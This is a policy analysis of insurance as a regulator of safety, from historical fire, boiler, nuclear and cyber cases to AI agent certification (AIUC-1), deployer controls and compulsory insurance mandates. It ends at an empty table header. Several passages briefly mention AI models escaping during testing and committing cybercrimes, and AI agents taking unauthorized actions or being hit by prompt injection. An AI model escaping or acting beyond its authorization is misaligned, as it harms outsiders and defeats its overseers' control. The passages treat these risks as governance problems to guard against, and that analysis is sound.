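Benjamin Franklin's fire mutual, the Philadelphia Contributionship, had surveyors inspect houses, charged more for dangerous ones and refused wooden ones. In 1781 it also stopped insuring houses with trees in front, because trees got in the way of firefighters. In 1784 some owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival that insured such houses for a higher price.

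The Contributionship's reputation for preventing fires is based on anecdotes. Nobody appears to have compared its houses with similar uninsured ones. A company that accepts only brick houses will see fewer fires whatever its surveyors do. Philadelphia also had volunteer fire companies before it had fire insurance.

Ordinary insurers did not always reward safety. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, spent money on fire protection, but his insurer refused to lower his premium. In 1835 he and other mill owners founded a mutual that inspected its members' mills and later pressed them to install sprinklers. This shows that a mutual can reward precautions that other insurers ignore. It is weaker evidence of how many fires the mutual prevented, because the owners who joined were already unusually careful.

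Electric lighting brought a new fire hazard in the 1880s and 1890s. Insurers sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to check the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, and a year later they paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It tested wires, switches and appliances against written standards and marked the products that passed, so that insurers and buyers could identify them. Trout and colleagues cite UL as proof that insurers can work together on a new technology.

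Insurers also wrote many of the early fire codes, which cities then turned into law. Electrical and building fires became far less deadly during the twentieth century, and the codes very probably contributed, as did professional fire brigades, better materials and, later, smoke alarms. No study separates the insurers' contribution from the other causes, and much of the codes' force came from city inspectors, who could stop a building from opening.

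Ben-Shahar and Logue point to the discounts that home insurers give for smoke detectors and sprinklers. These devices greatly reduce deaths and damage, but the discount improves safety only if it leads households to install them. If nine in ten households that claim the discount would have bought a smoke detector anyway, the insurer deserves credit for only one detector in ten. Insurers also rate how well each community writes and enforces its building code, and may charge more where the rating is poor. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect this to put pressure on local governments but do not measure how many codes it has changed.

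### Boilers and fuel tanks

In April 1865, boilers exploded on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana*, killing more than 1,000 people. The next year, a group of engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors examined boilers before the company insured them and regularly afterwards. The company typically spent more on inspections than on claims.

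Boilers suited inspection by insurers because corrosion and cracks usually develop slowly, a trained inspector can find many of them, and one explosion could destroy a factory. An owner who bought a policy was largely buying the inspector's skill, and the insurance served as a guarantee of that skill.

Boiler explosions were common in the United States around 1900 and became rare over the following decades, even though boilers ran at higher pressures. Here too, insurance is only one possible explanation. Steel improved, electric motors replaced many steam engines, and Massachusetts passed a strict boiler law in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. Engineers published a national boiler code in 1915, and many states adopted it. These states often let insurers' inspectors do the official inspections, which gave the inspectors legal authority.

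Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones would not show whether inspections prevent explosions, because careful owners may be more likely to buy insurance. Suppose careful owners' boilers explode once in 10,000 years of use and careless owners' boilers explode four times. If only the careful owners buy insurance, insured boilers will explode a quarter as often as uninsured ones, even if the inspectors never find a fault.

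Underground fuel tanks provide better evidence, because a change in the law moved owners from public funds to private insurance. American tank owners must show that they can pay to clean up a leak, and many states had set up funds for this. When owners had to buy private insurance instead, insurers charged them according to their tanks and past leaks. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that accidents fell by more than 20 percent. In Michigan alone, this prevented an estimated 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved $400 million.

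This is among the clearest measured effects of risk-based pricing, but the study compared private insurance with a public fund that gave owners little reason to be careful. The result corresponds to the fall from 13 fires to 11 in the factory example, which Abraham and Schwarcz would accept. The study does not show that insured owners had fewer leaks than they would have if they had paid for every leak themselves.

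### Crash tests and airbags

IIHS, the institute that studied Waymo's crash record, was founded in 1959. It crashes new cars into barriers, publishes ratings and gives its top awards only to cars that pass several tests. The federal government began rating cars in frontal crashes in 1979, and IIHS in 1995. For these ratings, the dates do not support Ben-Shahar and Logue, and Trout after them, who credit insurers with testing crashworthiness long before the government did. IIHS did add tests that the government lacked, including one in which only a small part of the car's front hits the barrier.

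IIHS found in its own research that drivers of cars with its best rating in the original frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst. When the test began, about half of the cars did badly, and now nearly all get the best rating. But manufacturers were also responding to federal standards, lawsuits and buyers who wanted safer cars, and might have made some of these improvements without the ratings.

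The small-overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, gives stronger evidence that IIHS tests change cars. At first IIHS tested only the driver's side, and many manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small sport-utility vehicles that had earned the best rating on the driver's side. Only one did as well on that side. Federal rules or a general interest in safety would not explain why manufacturers had protected one side so much better than the other. The result also shows that manufacturers may improve only what a test measures. IIHS soon began rating the passenger's side too.

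Crash ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) work mainly by influencing which cars people buy and how manufacturers design them, so they can affect safety even if no insurer changes a premium. Insurers fund the IIHS jointly, so none of them can benefit from its work while leaving the others to pay for it.

Insurers may have saved more lives through lobbying than through the prices they charge. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. State Farm and other insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the cancellation. The government estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017. Nobody can say how many of these depended on the lawsuit, since Congress could have required airbags without it. The insurers also stood to gain financially,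 because airbags were expected to reduce injury claims.

Pricing can also change how people drive. Trout describes an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer while monitored. But Trout also cites research by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance.

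### Nuclear operators' peer review

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators realised that an accident at one plant could close every plant. Within nine months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch the staff at work and grade the plant. INPO shares the grades with the operators' chief executives but does not publish them.

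The accident also showed that operators had too little property insurance. The plant's owner had $300 million of cover, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. In 1980 operators set up a mutual, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying replacement power during a long shutdown. A plant must belong to INPO to get this cover, and a bad INPO grade can raise its premium. The Price-Anderson Act separately requires liability insurance. The pool of insurers that provides it also inspects plants, and Trout reports that the pool adjusts each plant's premium based on an engineering score.

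The plants' record improved. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year because something had gone wrong, but by the 2000s this happened less than once a year. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and 90 percent in 2002, partly because they had fewer breakdowns.

Peer review probably improved safety, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wrote many new rules after Three Mile Island and had its own inspectors at every plant. Operators gained experience, and new electricity markets in the 1990s made each day of lost output more expensive. Because INPO's grades and the mutual's premiums changed operators' incentives at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much the insurance added.

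Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest that peer pressure needed the backing of a public regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards.

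### Cyber insurance from data breaches to ransomware

The first cyber policies appeared in the mid-to-late 1990s, but a change in the law created most of the early demand. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report the theft of personal data. Customers who learned of a theft could sue, so businesses wanted insurance for the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which companies that had a data breach spent an average of $1.07 million each on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying customers.

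Businesses also claimed on their general liability policies. After hackers stole the personal details of millions of PlayStation users in 2011, Sony asked its insurers to defend it against the resulting lawsuits. In 2014 a New York judge ruled that they did not have to, because the hackers, not Sony, had disclosed the data. The same year, ISO published an exclusion for data breaches, which moved more of this risk into separate cyber policies. ISO has since published similar exclusions for AI.

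The American government hoped that insurers selling those policies would learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for them and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to make the market grow.

For several years cyber insurers competed for customers and asked them fairly few questions. Then criminals turned to ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Claims by American policyholders rose from about a third of premiums in 2017 to about two thirds in 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, so the move to remote work in 2020, which Trout blames, cannot explain all of it. By late 2021 the average American buyer was paying more than twice as much as a year before.

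Insurers also began to ask applicants much more about security, using long questionnaires about backups, software updates and staff training. Many refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password.

An insurer seldom checks all these answers unless the customer makes a claim. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used MFA, but Travelers found that MFA protected only the firewall. They agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. A case like this gives other customers a reason to answer truthfully, but it came too late to prevent the attack on the manufacturer.

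In 2019 Lloyd's of London told its underwriters to make every policy either include or exclude cyber losses, to end "silent" cyber cover. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020 and was extended to other types in stages by July 2021. It let insurers see and price what they were covering, but many customers lost cover and would have had to buy it separately.

The NotPetya attack of 2017 had shown how expensive such ambiguity could be. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and Western governments blamed the Russian military. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million under a property policy, but its insurer, Zurich, refused to pay because the policy excluded "hostile or warlike" acts. The two companies settled in 2022. In a larger dispute over Merck's losses, a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that a similar exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack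 on a company far from any fighting. Merck and its remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court ruled. By then Lloyd's had ordered its underwriters to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from new cyber policies, starting on March 31, 2023.

### Whether cyber insurers improved security

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance covers losses from attacks and helps companies avoid liability but "does little to actually strengthen their cybersecurity". Their main evidence is that most insurers base premiums on a customer's revenue and industry. Insurers do this because testing a large company's systems is expensive and a questionnaire can miss a great deal, such as old accounts where the company forgot to turn on multi-factor authentication. If companies with good and bad security pay the same premium, the premium gives them no reason to improve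 their security.

They also find that insurers collected too little information to learn what works. Companies hid many attacks, and criminals changed their methods. Insurers sometimes avoided detailed reports on an attack because people suing the customer might obtain them. In 2022, a decade after the experts' meeting, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to the government.

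Insurance may have encouraged some ransomware attacks. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that ransoms paid by insurers help criminals fund further attacks, which increases demand for insurance. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately increase risk. Companies without insurance may also pay ransoms to get their files back.

Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism of insurers' pricing is convincing, but an insurer can change behaviour without offering a discount. A company that cannot buy cover without multi-factor authentication (MFA) has a strong reason to install it, even if its premium depends only on revenue. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making MFA standard, although it gives no data. Technology companies and regulators were also promoting MFA.

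Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, report that 76 percent of companies surveyed in 2024 said they had increased their security investment in order to apply for cyber insurance. The companies were describing their own motives, and the report was published by the Geneva Association, an insurers' association. Pain and Romanosky also acknowledge that insurers still struggle to tell safer customers from riskier ones. In another survey they cite, almost a third of respondents did not know whether their policy included free security services.

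The best newer evidence links particular controls to fewer claims. The broker Marsh compared thousands of companies' questionnaires with their claims. TechIntelPro gives the main results from August 2025:

| Control | Reduction in the likelihood of a breach |
|---|---|
| Rehearsing the response to an attack | 13% |
| Software that detects attacks on laptops and other devices | 10% for each additional 25% of devices |
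| MFA that resists fake login pages | 9% |

If the reductions for detection software compound, a company that goes from protecting none of its devices to protecting all of them would lower its likelihood of a breach by about 34 percent. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that nearly every company in the study had some form of MFA, so MFA no longer distinguished safe customers from risky ones.

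These figures show that insurers ask about sensible things, but not that asking reduced claims. A company that rehearses for attacks is probably careful in other ways, and Marsh sells both cyber cover and security advice. The estimates also vary a good deal. Computer Weekly reported that in Marsh's 2023 study, companies with detection software were 2.23 times less likely to have an incident, a reduction of about 55 percent. The most effective control in that study was hardening, which means setting up servers and other systems securely from the start. Insurance Business reported that companies that automated hardening were almost six times less likely to have an incident, yet it was not among the three controls insurers recommended most.

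Daniel Woods's research on insurance claims, described in Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, suggests that the requirement for multi-factor authentication (MFA) was well chosen but poorly enforced. Stolen passwords and a failure to enforce MFA were the root cause of about 40 to 60 percent of incidents.

The recovery in insurers' results also doesn't prove that their customers became safer. Claims have fallen back to about the same share of premiums as before the pandemic, but raising prices lowers that share even if claims stay the same. If an insurer doubles its prices and pays the same claims, the share falls from 67 to 33.5 percent. Insurers probably helped to spread a few basic controls after 2020, but nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented. To do so, a researcher would have to compare companies that an insurer forced to adopt a control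 with similar companies that it did not.

### When insurers have made a difference

Insurers have improved safety most where the danger stays the same long enough to inspect. Cyber security is harder to inspect than a boiler because hackers look for weaknesses that the insurer's questionnaire leaves out, whereas corrosion does not adapt to inspections. Insurers also struggle with harms that take years to appear. Asbestos made people ill decades after they breathed it in, so an insurer could not raise a careless company's premium in time to change its behaviour.

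Insurers also have more reason to invest in a customer's safety when the policy is large. A $50,000 inspection that cuts the yearly chance of a total loss from 2 to 1 percent saves an insurer an expected $1 million on a $100 million policy, but only $10,000 on a $1 million policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Environmental insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout reviews, cover for frequent, minor pollution had little effect on safety or made it worse, while cover for disasters such as oil spills improved it.

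Safety research also needs a funder that keeps the benefit, such as a mutual or a jointly funded institute like IIHS. Cyber insurers were competing for customers in a growing market, and a company that disliked one insurer's demands could often find another that demanded less. The Philadelphia homeowners who wanted to keep their trees had also turned to another insurer.

Strict liability helps as well, because it leaves an insurer less to gain from legal tactics such as avoiding detailed incident reports.

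Government enforcement was part of nearly every success. Fire codes, boiler inspections and fuel tank insurance all became legal requirements, and nuclear operators knew that a federal agency could close their plants. IIHS is a partial exception, because manufacturers redesigned cars for a test that no law required them to pass. The pressure came instead from the millions of buyers who could look up a rating before choosing a car.

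## Whether underwriting could enforce AI safety practice

Insurance gives customers less reason to be careful, so insurers can make AI safer only if they prevent more harm than their cover encourages. In a December 2025 paper, Trout calls this outcome a net regulatory effect and works out when it is likely.

Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on safety but spends only $60 million without insurance, and would cut this to $45 million if insured. Insurance would then improve safety if the insurer's requirements added more than $15 million, and worsen it if they added less. If the developer already spent $100 million, the insurer would have nothing to improve. Trout therefore starts with the reasons developers might take too little care, then considers whether insurers could correct them.

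### Why frontier developers might take too little care

Competition discourages many accidents that hurt a developer's own customers, because a company whose model keeps inventing facts will lose business. Trout sees the largest role for insurers in rare disasters that hurt outsiders. One of the paper's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed smaller incidents of this kind.

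| Problem | Why it reduces care | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited assets | A developer cannot lose more than it owns | Charge for the risk in advance |
| A race for customers | Spending goes to whatever helps the next model sell | Require the same minimum precautions of every developer |
| Under-funded shared research | Rivals benefit from safety research they did not pay for | Fund research for all its customers |
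| Overconfidence | Founders who underestimate the risks move fastest | Have experienced underwriters estimate the losses |
| Expected bailouts | The public may pay part of the cost | Take over some emergency payments to victims |

Trout had earlier treated limited assets as the main problem but now thinks the other problems matter at least as much. Trout supports this by predicting that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This also counts against insurance, because a chief executive who would ignore a $20 billion reserve might ignore a premium too.

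Trout argues that the race harms safety, citing news reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its team working on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but the survey didn't measure what companies spend. All this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier.

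Overconfidence becomes more dangerous as the number of developers grows. Suppose five developers each have a 5 percent chance of judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. An insurer that reviewed all five could catch some of these mistakes, but a flaw in its review could affect all five decisions.

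Trout expects that an insurer covering every frontier developer would fund shared research on testing and controlling existing models, but not research on speculative new ways of building AI that would not improve its customers' current products.

The argument that the prospect of bailouts makes developers careless is the weakest. Trout's brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the companies responsible got little lasting help from the public. Developers may also expect harsh new regulation after a disaster, which would make them more careful.

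### When insurers can make a difference

Even where developers take too little care, insurers may not be able to make them take more. Trout identifies four conditions that affect how hard insurers try and how well they succeed. The last column applies these conditions to frontier developers in late 2026.

| Condition | Insurers do more when | Frontier developers now |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | The law is clear and losses come from large accidents | The law is unsettled, and many feared disasters involve criminals |
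| Customer | A few large companies hold the policies | A few large companies dominate |
| Insurer | It specialises in the industry, or its customers own it | No mutual for frontier developers exists |
| Market | One insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | A customer can take that benefit to a rival insurer |

Only the second condition clearly favours insurers. Criminal misuse is particularly difficult to address because an insurer cannot inspect the criminal or charge the criminal a premium. It can only press the developer to make misuse harder.

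A single insurer covering every AI developer would want the most careless ones to match the industry's common practice, which courts often use to judge a company's care in negligence cases. But the insurer might resist raising that standard, because a higher one would make its other customers easier to sue. Strict liability avoids this problem.

Moral hazard depends mainly on the policy limit, so the cover that frontier developers have today probably does little to weaken their incentives to avoid harm. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is small compared with what it could owe after a disaster. But the low limit gives insurers less reason to pay for a thorough inspection, especially if many of them share the policy.

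### From the AIUC-1 standard to an insurance policy

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025, is the most developed attempt to link AI safety checks to insurance. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled the standard on credit ratings and on SOC 2, a common audit of how technology companies protect customers' data. It has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to the listing for Cabahu's *axigetik*, a service that supports applicants.

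A company that sells an AI agent goes through five steps:

1. It chooses which agent to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard, describes companies with several agents as typically starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC compares the company's policies, safeguards and testing with the standard, and helps it fix any gaps.
3. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes a report. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs.
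4. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts, and issues a certificate if the company meets the standard.
5. The company can then apply for AIUC's insurance.

The assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. The audit is annual, but Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says testing continues every quarter. A company that updates its agent every two weeks would still release about six versions between tests.

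The tests cover problems such as unauthorized actions by the agent and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Some other controls depend more on documents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls under which a company must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. An auditor could therefore find a written policy where an underwriter would want a test result.

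In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser identifies several conflicts of interest in the certification. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides what to submit. That company also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous.

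AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. This is a fair point, but other insurers back AIUC's policies, so AIUC may bear only part of a loss. And if a company buys a certificate but no insurance, its later accidents produce no claims under AIUC's policies.

Passing AIUC's tests shows that an agent resisted the attacks AIUC tried. Insurers have not yet published evidence that certified agents have fewer accidents, or that better scores on other AI tests are linked to fewer accidents.

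AIUC's insurance also mainly covers mistakes that hurt its customers' clients. Trout, who works at AIUC, expects insurance to add least to safety for these accidents, because companies already lose business when their products fail. A certificate may still help buyers choose the safer of two agents, if it is hard enough to get.

### What insurers can require of deployers

An insurer has the most influence over a deployer's own controls. It can require the deployer to give an agent access only to the systems it needs, log the agent's actions, and have a person approve large payments. None of this requires access to the foundation model's internals.

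Suppose a retailer's AI refund agent causes $500,000 of losses a year when it works alone, and $100,000 when staff approve large refunds. Staff approval costs $250,000 a year. An uninsured retailer would pay for it because it prevents $400,000 of losses.

| | Retailer saves | Insurer saves | Does the retailer keep approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $400,000 | – | Yes |
| The insurer pays 80% of losses and sets no conditions | $80,000 | $320,000 | No |
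| The insurer requires approval and cuts the premium by $320,000 | $400,000 | Nothing after the discount | Yes |

The insurer's condition restores the precaution that its own policy had made unprofitable. But the retailer was already paying for approval before it had insurance, so customers are no safer than they were then. The condition would make them safer only if the retailer had underestimated the risk, or if customers bore losses that the retailer did not have to pay for.

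The insurer must also check that staff review the refunds. If the log shows one employee approving 500 refunds an hour, each decision takes about seven seconds, which is too short for a proper review. Trout and colleagues recommend regular testing while a policy is in force, and suggest that model providers help insurers monitor whether customers keep their safeguards on. They also want insurers to consider requiring a technical report on the cause before settling a major claim.

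Testing a small customer's AI agent could cost more than the premium, so the insurer will probably rely on a questionnaire or on a certificate for the product the customer bought.

### What insurers can require of frontier developers

An insurer could require a frontier developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and keep agents off the internet during testing. The insurer would need to know what happens inside the company, because some of the largest risks arise before a model goes on sale.

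Frontier developers let some outside evaluators test models before release, and a few let evaluators' staff work inside the company. An insurer would learn different things from each kind of access.

| Access | What an evaluator could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | How the model responds to customers | Models that only the developer's staff use |
| Testing before release | Whether a nearly finished model has dangerous abilities | Accidents during training and earlier tests |
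| Staff inside the company | Internal models, incident records and security | Anything the developer withholds |

An AIUC-1 auditor reviews code and logs, and so sees more than an ordinary customer, but the audit covers an agent that the company sells. An insurer covering the risks of internal models would need something closer to the third kind of access. It would also need the developer's permission to use another evaluator's findings, which could include trade secrets or security weaknesses.

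Insurers have one legal advantage over other outsiders. A developer that hid a failed safety test from its insurer could lose its policy, as a manufacturer did after giving Travelers a false answer about its cyber security. But cancelling a policy after a disaster could leave the victims with less money.

Expertise is another obstacle, because most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. Trout suggests that a mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does for its inspections, but those engineers would have to judge rivals they might later work for.

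Even a well-informed insurer may be unable to offer a discount large enough to change a developer's safety practice. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. A $300 million policy at 10 percent would cost $30 million a year, so halving the premium would save the developer $15 million. Anthropic took in $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, or about $3.8 billion a month. If delaying a model for safety tests cost 5 percent of one month's revenue, the company would lose about $190 million, almost 13 times the premium savings.

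At the same rate, halving the premium on a policy at Trout's $20 billion ceiling would save $1 billion a year, enough to pay for that delay. But no insurer is known to sell that much cover for AI. A developer that expects to dominate a market worth trillions might also give up the $1 billion a year to stay ahead.

An insurer's threat to refuse cover would be stronger if a developer could not do business without cover. Large clients often insist on general liability and cyber insurance, but a developer could satisfy them with policies that exclude AI disasters. Insurers would have much more influence if a law required cover for those disasters.

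Trout argues that even a crude premium could help. An insurer that cannot tell whether a developer is careful can still charge the developer more as its models reach more users. This gives the developer a reason to expand more slowly, though not to take more care with each model.

### Licensed verification bodies

Insurers would not need to inspect every customer themselves if they could rely on a trusted outside inspector. Under a model that Fathom promotes, a state sets safety goals and approves private organisations to check whether AI products meet them. Companies take part voluntarily, and in return they get a seal of approval and some help if someone sues them.

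Connecticut was the first state to set up a pilot of this kind, in section 47 of *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The governor signed the act on June 2, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Changes to Used Car Warranty Requirements Under Public Act 26-100*). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot's results.

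The pilot will probably begin in July 2027, so insurers have no results from it yet. BABL AI, an audit firm, says an earlier law set the start date as July 1, 2027, and the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes the replacement provisions as substantially similar.

Other states have done less. Virginia passed a law in spring 2026 that only orders a study of the idea. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed similar private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and Ohio legislators have their own bill. Neither bill had become law by May 2026. That month, Fathom counted Connecticut as the second state, after Virginia, to advance the model through legislation.

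Insurers can lose money on an inspection if the customer soon moves to a rival. A shared verification report could solve this problem, because the customer would pay for one inspection that any insurer could use. But the customer then also chooses the verifier, so Connecticut's pilot could have the same conflict of interest as AIUC-1. The state can at least refuse to approve a lax verifier, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors.

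The content of the checks also matters. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) summary of the earlier Connecticut bill, the aim is compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. An underwriter could use a report on that compliance when insuring a hiring tool, but might learn little from it about whether a frontier model could escape during testing.

The legal reward could also save insurers money without preventing harm. Suppose a company faces 20 claims a year of $100,000 each and loses half of them, at a cost of $1 million. If verification helps it persuade courts that it took care, so that it loses only 30 percent, the cost falls to $600,000. The insurer saves $400,000 even if just as many people are hurt, so it would have reason to prefer verified customers whether or not the verifiers do good work.

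Trout doubts that such laws are necessary for ordinary product accidents. AI companies can already buy certificates and insurance to reassure their customers, which makes it harder to argue that the market has failed. The argument for public action is stronger for catastrophic risks, where no comparable market exists.

### Objections to insurers as AI regulators

Critics of private certification worry that it will produce paperwork instead of safety. Supporters of AIUC-1 answer that an agent must pass technical tests. In Zeno.FM's podcast episode *AIUC-1*, Schellman and AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani argue that the link to insurance gives the tester a financial stake in the result. This is a good answer for prompt injection, which testers can try for themselves, but a much weaker one for catastrophic misuse if a company can meet the requirement with a document. For this reason, Zeltser advises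 buyers to examine the testing behind the standard's safety and society sections.

Competition among insurers could weaken even good safety requirements. If one insurer requires human approval for large refunds and charges $40,000, a rival might drop the requirement and charge $35,000. The rival may accept losses for a few years to win customers and collect claims data. Competition can also reward insurers for finding cheap precautions that work, but AI insurers have few claims to learn from.

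Trout expects less of this undercutting for catastrophic risks, because an insurer cannot safely write large policies and wait to see what happens. Insurers are more likely to refuse cover or exclude the worst losses. That protects them from a reckless price war but leaves nobody with money at stake checking the developer.

Liability insurers have no financial reason to prevent harms that never lead to a claim. Trout accepts this limit and gives the decline of American newsrooms as an example of a harm with many causes and no obvious defendant. Similarly, if thousands of AI agents from different companies together disrupted a market, each victim might be unable to prove which company caused their loss. Stricter liability would help only where victims can identify someone to sue, so governments would have to deal with the remaining harms directly.

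Insurers could also gain power over AI companies without answering to the public. If buyers insisted on AIUC-1, a start-up that failed the assessment might lose its customers and have no public body to appeal to. Trout points out that members of a mutual can vote for its board, but this would make the insurer accountable to AI developers rather than to the people their products might injure. A public regulator could reduce the problem by requiring insurers to publish their standards and explain refusals.

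Insurers might also lobby for weaker liability laws, which would reduce their claims without making anyone safer. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and cites a study of American liability reforms that found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. The incentive to lobby would be stronger if a few AI developers owned their insurer, because weaker laws would save them money both as insurers and as defendants.

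Some scholars fear that private regulation would leave governments without the staff and knowledge to regulate AI themselves. Trout considers this a serious concern but argues that public and private regulation can support each other. Insurers can try out precautions that governments later make compulsory, and the threat of public regulation can keep private inspectors strict. That threat works only if a government agency understands the technology well enough to take over. If Connecticut left all its technical work to the five verifiers, it would struggle to tell whether they had missed something.

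## Proposals for compulsory insurance

An insurer has little influence over a developer that can do business without insurance. Several scholars have proposed making insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers and federal law does for nuclear plants. Some places already require driverless car companies to carry insurance, but the newer proposals would apply mainly to developers of foundation models.

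### Compensation and deterrence

Compulsory insurance can aim to compensate victims, to make companies more careful, or both. Compensating victims requires enough money and a simple way to claim it. Making companies more careful requires someone outside the company who can judge its precautions and who loses money if the company is careless.

Suppose a law requires $1 billion of cover, and every developer pays the same premium of $50 million a year. Victims of a disaster can collect the $1 billion, but no developer lowers its premium by being careful. If the insurer instead charges careful developers $30 million and careless ones $90 million, and makes each pay the first $200 million of any loss, they all have a reason to be careful. But victims will be $200 million short if the developer is bankrupt.

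The two aims also conflict when a developer has lied to its insurer about safety tests. Letting the insurer refuse to pay would discourage lying but leave victims with less. One compromise for AI is to follow Britain's law on automated vehicles, under which the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from a policyholder who broke certain rules.

Compulsory insurance helps victims more when the developer has fewer assets. If a start-up has $100 million in assets, a $2 billion policy would raise the most that victims could collect from $100 million to $2.1 billion. The same policy would add only about 1.5 percent to the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. For the richest developers, a mandate of this size therefore makes sense mainly if the insurer prevents accidents.

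### Bonds, reserves and other proof

Many laws let companies choose how to prove that they can pay for harm. Lawyers call such proof financial responsibility, and insurance is only one form of it.

| Form of proof | Who bears the loss | Who has a reason to check safety |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer, above the retention | The insurer |
| Surety bond (another company's promise to pay claims) | The developer, which must repay the surety | The surety, mainly if the developer might be unable to repay |
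| Guarantee from a parent company | The parent | The parent |
| Reserve | The developer | Only the developer |
| Industry fund | Every company that pays into it | Nobody, unless contributions reflect risk |

Trout opposes letting developers hold assets in reserve instead of buying insurance, because a reserve brings in no outsider to correct an overconfident founder or to fund research that helps the whole industry. A reserve does avoid moral hazard, since the developer loses its own money.

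Trout expects compensation funds to create the worst moral hazard, citing the American oil spill fund. The fund's main income is a fixed tax per barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. But Trout also argues that a crude insurance premium, based on the size of a developer's operations, would usefully slow the race to expand. A tax per barrel discourages activity in the same way, so the fund is worse than insurance only if insurers do more than charge by size.

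### Broad and narrow mandates

Trout's December 2025 paper compares two designs. One is a broad, shallow and permissive mandate, which would apply to many developers and deployers, require each to carry about $100 million of cover, and allow exclusions and self-insurance. Insurers would probably compete to sell these policies, but Trout expects them to exclude catastrophes, make only some effort to assess the risk, and wait for claims data. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Businesses would at least learn whether they had AI cover, because insurers would add explicit terms to policies that are now silent about AI.

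Trout prefers a narrow, deep and restrictive mandate. Only the few leading developers would have to buy insurance, each with about $2 billion or more of cover against named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or widespread failures of AI agents. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and could not be a captive that insures only its parent. Mandatory insurance would remove one reason for insurers to neglect safety, because customers could not drop their cover once they became safer.

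| Design | Who must insure | Against what | Required amount | Does self-insurance count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
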